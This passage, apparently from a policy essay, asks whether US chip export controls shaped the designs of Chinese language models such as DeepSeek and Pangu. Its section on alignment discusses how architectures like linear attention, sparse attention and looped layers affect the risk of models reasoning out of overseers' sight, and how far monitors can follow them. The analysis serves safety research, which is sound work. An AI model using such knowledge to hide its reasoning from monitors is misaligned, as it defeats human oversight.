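The effect of a particular chip on model design is clearest in Huawei's models. In May 2025 the company described Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters trained on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. Its researchers simulated many possible designs to find one that would run efficiently on those chips. For a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, they divided the experts into equal groups and made every token use the same number from each group, so that no chip would have to wait for another. DeepSeek had done nearly the reverse by concentrating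 a token's experts on a few machines.

But both Pangu models are mixture-of-experts transformers. Hooker's hardware lottery suggests that a separate Chinese chip industry could eventually favour a different paradigm, but so far it has led to an architecture very similar to DeepSeek's. Some developers have also found Huawei's chips hard to use for training. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and gone back to Nvidia's.

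### Did the controls cause these designs?

At first sight, the timing is consistent with the idea that export controls shaped the design of Chinese models. DeepSeek published its main innovations in 2024 and 2025, after the controls began. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Meta, which had all the H100s it wanted, trained Llama 3.1 405B as a dense model that year and said it had chosen the simpler design for stability.

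On closer inspection, the timing is less convincing evidence that the controls shaped Chinese model design. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in November 2023, was a dense transformer much like Meta's. The controls were then 13 months old, and BIS had just blocked the H800. Designs may take time to adapt, or DeepSeek's later innovations may have had another cause.

One possible explanation is the size of the company. Zhao and colleagues contrast DeepSeek with firms that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Meta. Alibaba faced the same controls as DeepSeek, but its flagship open model of September 2024, Qwen2.5 72B, was dense and used the same kind of attention as Llama. If the controls had forced Chinese companies to economise in DeepSeek's way, Alibaba should have done so too.

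DeepSeek's engineers had also chosen to work with slow connections between chips before export controls forced them to. In 2021 DeepSeek's parent company, the investment fund High-Flyer, began building a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. It roughly halved the cost by buying a cheaper version of the chip with much slower connections and writing software to compensate. The team therefore had years of practice at working around slow connections when the H800 arrived.

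Nor did the main ideas originate in China after 2022:

| Method | Notable Chinese release | Earlier work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeekMoE, January 2024 | Google's GLaM, December 2021 |
| Smaller attention cache | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Google's multi-query attention, 2019 |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Inflection-2, November 2023 |
| Few full-attention layers | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | AI21's Jamba, March 2024 |
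| Sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | OpenAI's Sparse Transformer, 2019 |

The earlier versions were often cruder. OpenAI's sparse attention followed fixed patterns, while DeepSeek's learns which tokens to read. But companies with unrestricted access to chips wanted the same savings. GLaM used only 8% of its parameters for each token, not far from V3's 5.5%. The French company Mistral released a popular mixture of experts in December 2023, and Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was one. Nvidia, which is unlikely to be short of its own chips, published models in 2025 that replace most of their attention layers with Mamba layers.

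Meta switched to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released that August, also used them. These models are weaker evidence because both companies could have learned from V3 by then.

Chinese companies also had more chips than the export rules suggest. Until November 2026 they could rent restricted chips abroad (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). Others arrived illegally. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. This is only one firm's estimate, but senators were concerned enough about smuggling to question Nvidia's chief executive about it on 3 December (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia,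 its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

The controls most likely changed details, such as how DeepSeek divided V3's training among its chips, and made Chinese companies more eager for savings that companies everywhere wanted. They may have brought some of those savings forward by months. They probably didn't change the paradigm, because Chinese and Western designs are so similar. The strongest argument for a larger effect is that Huawei's chips would have had far fewer customers if Nvidia could have sold freely. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance in chips, and in 2014 had set a goal of leading the industry by 2030.

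The November rule may allow a better test. If the rule works, Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad will have to change their plans within months, while those that trained on chips in China will not. Researchers could compare the two groups' designs before and after the rule, which would separate the effect of the shortage from trends that affect everyone. They would need to know where each company trained its models, which few companies disclose.

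### Easier or harder to align?

Several of DeepSeek's methods make little difference to alignment. Sending data while the chips calculate affects timing but doesn't change what the model computes. Latent attention is different from latent reasoning, which is more worrying. It only compresses what each layer stores, so the model still has to write out long reasoning.

Mixtures of experts are harder to analyse than dense models, as Barez and colleagues explained, but Western developers have accepted that cost too.

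By the measure of opaque serial depth, the MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot models that use linear attention should be much closer to transformers than to recurrent networks. Linear attention looks more dangerous because it passes an internal state from token to token, as do the recurrent networks that allow long hidden reasoning, but it updates that state differently. In MiniMax's version, the state is a running total in which older contributions fade at a fixed rate. A circuit can add these contributions in pairs, as it can for ordinary attention, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A traditional recurrent network has no similar shortcut, because each state passes through a nonlinear function before the next token arrives. Alibaba's and Moonshot's updates are more complicated but still linear in the state, so their depth should also grow logarithmically.

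Sparse attention might even help overseers a little. When a V3.2 layer picks 2,048 tokens out of 100,000, a researcher can rule out the other 98% as direct inputs to that step. In V4, the list of selected entries is less informative because the entries are merged. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well overseers can monitor these models and otherwise similar ones with full attention, so all of this is inferred from the designs.

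The economic effect could matter more. DeepSeek's savings on long texts make it cheaper for a model to write out its reasoning, so a developer gains less by moving the reasoning inside the network. The savings may therefore lower the monitorability tax. They also make it cheaper to run agents for days. Such agents can produce far more text than people can read, so overseers would depend more on automatic monitors.

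The readability of models could therefore depend on which input a government restricts. Developers who are short of memory have a reason to loop layers, since 60 layers run twice do as much arithmetic as 120 layers but need half the memory. Researchers at ByteDance and several universities published small looped models in October 2025, and reported that one with 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion. Looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so a shortage of computing power gives developers no reason to use it. The H20 chip creates that kind of shortage, because it has fast memory but does arithmetic slowly. This combination suits a model that writes long texts one token at a time.

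A government that wanted to protect readable reasoning might therefore restrict chips' arithmetic performance but not their memory. The US restricted memory too in 2024, and no official appears to have considered how this might affect monitorability. The effect is probably small compared with that of commercial pressures, since OpenAI looped Astra's layers even though it faced no export controls.

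### How the designs spread abroad

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax have all released model weights and described their methods, so companies with plenty of chips can benefit from their work too. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's basic layout in July 2025. Mistral did much the same with Mistral Large 3 that December. It trained the model on H200s, which Chinese companies could not yet legally import, so the design's appeal evidently doesn't depend on a shortage of chips.

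Chinese models' large share of downloads also means that many researchers and small companies abroad now work with these designs by default. V3 was trained with too little compute to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a European company that built a similar model might also avoid the heavier duties that apply above it.

It is much less clear whether the leading American companies have borrowed anything from DeepSeek. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are sparse mixtures of experts but don't use latent attention, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses enough about its best models for outsiders to check. If they have adopted DeepSeek's methods, export controls meant to keep China behind have helped slightly to make American models cheaper to run.
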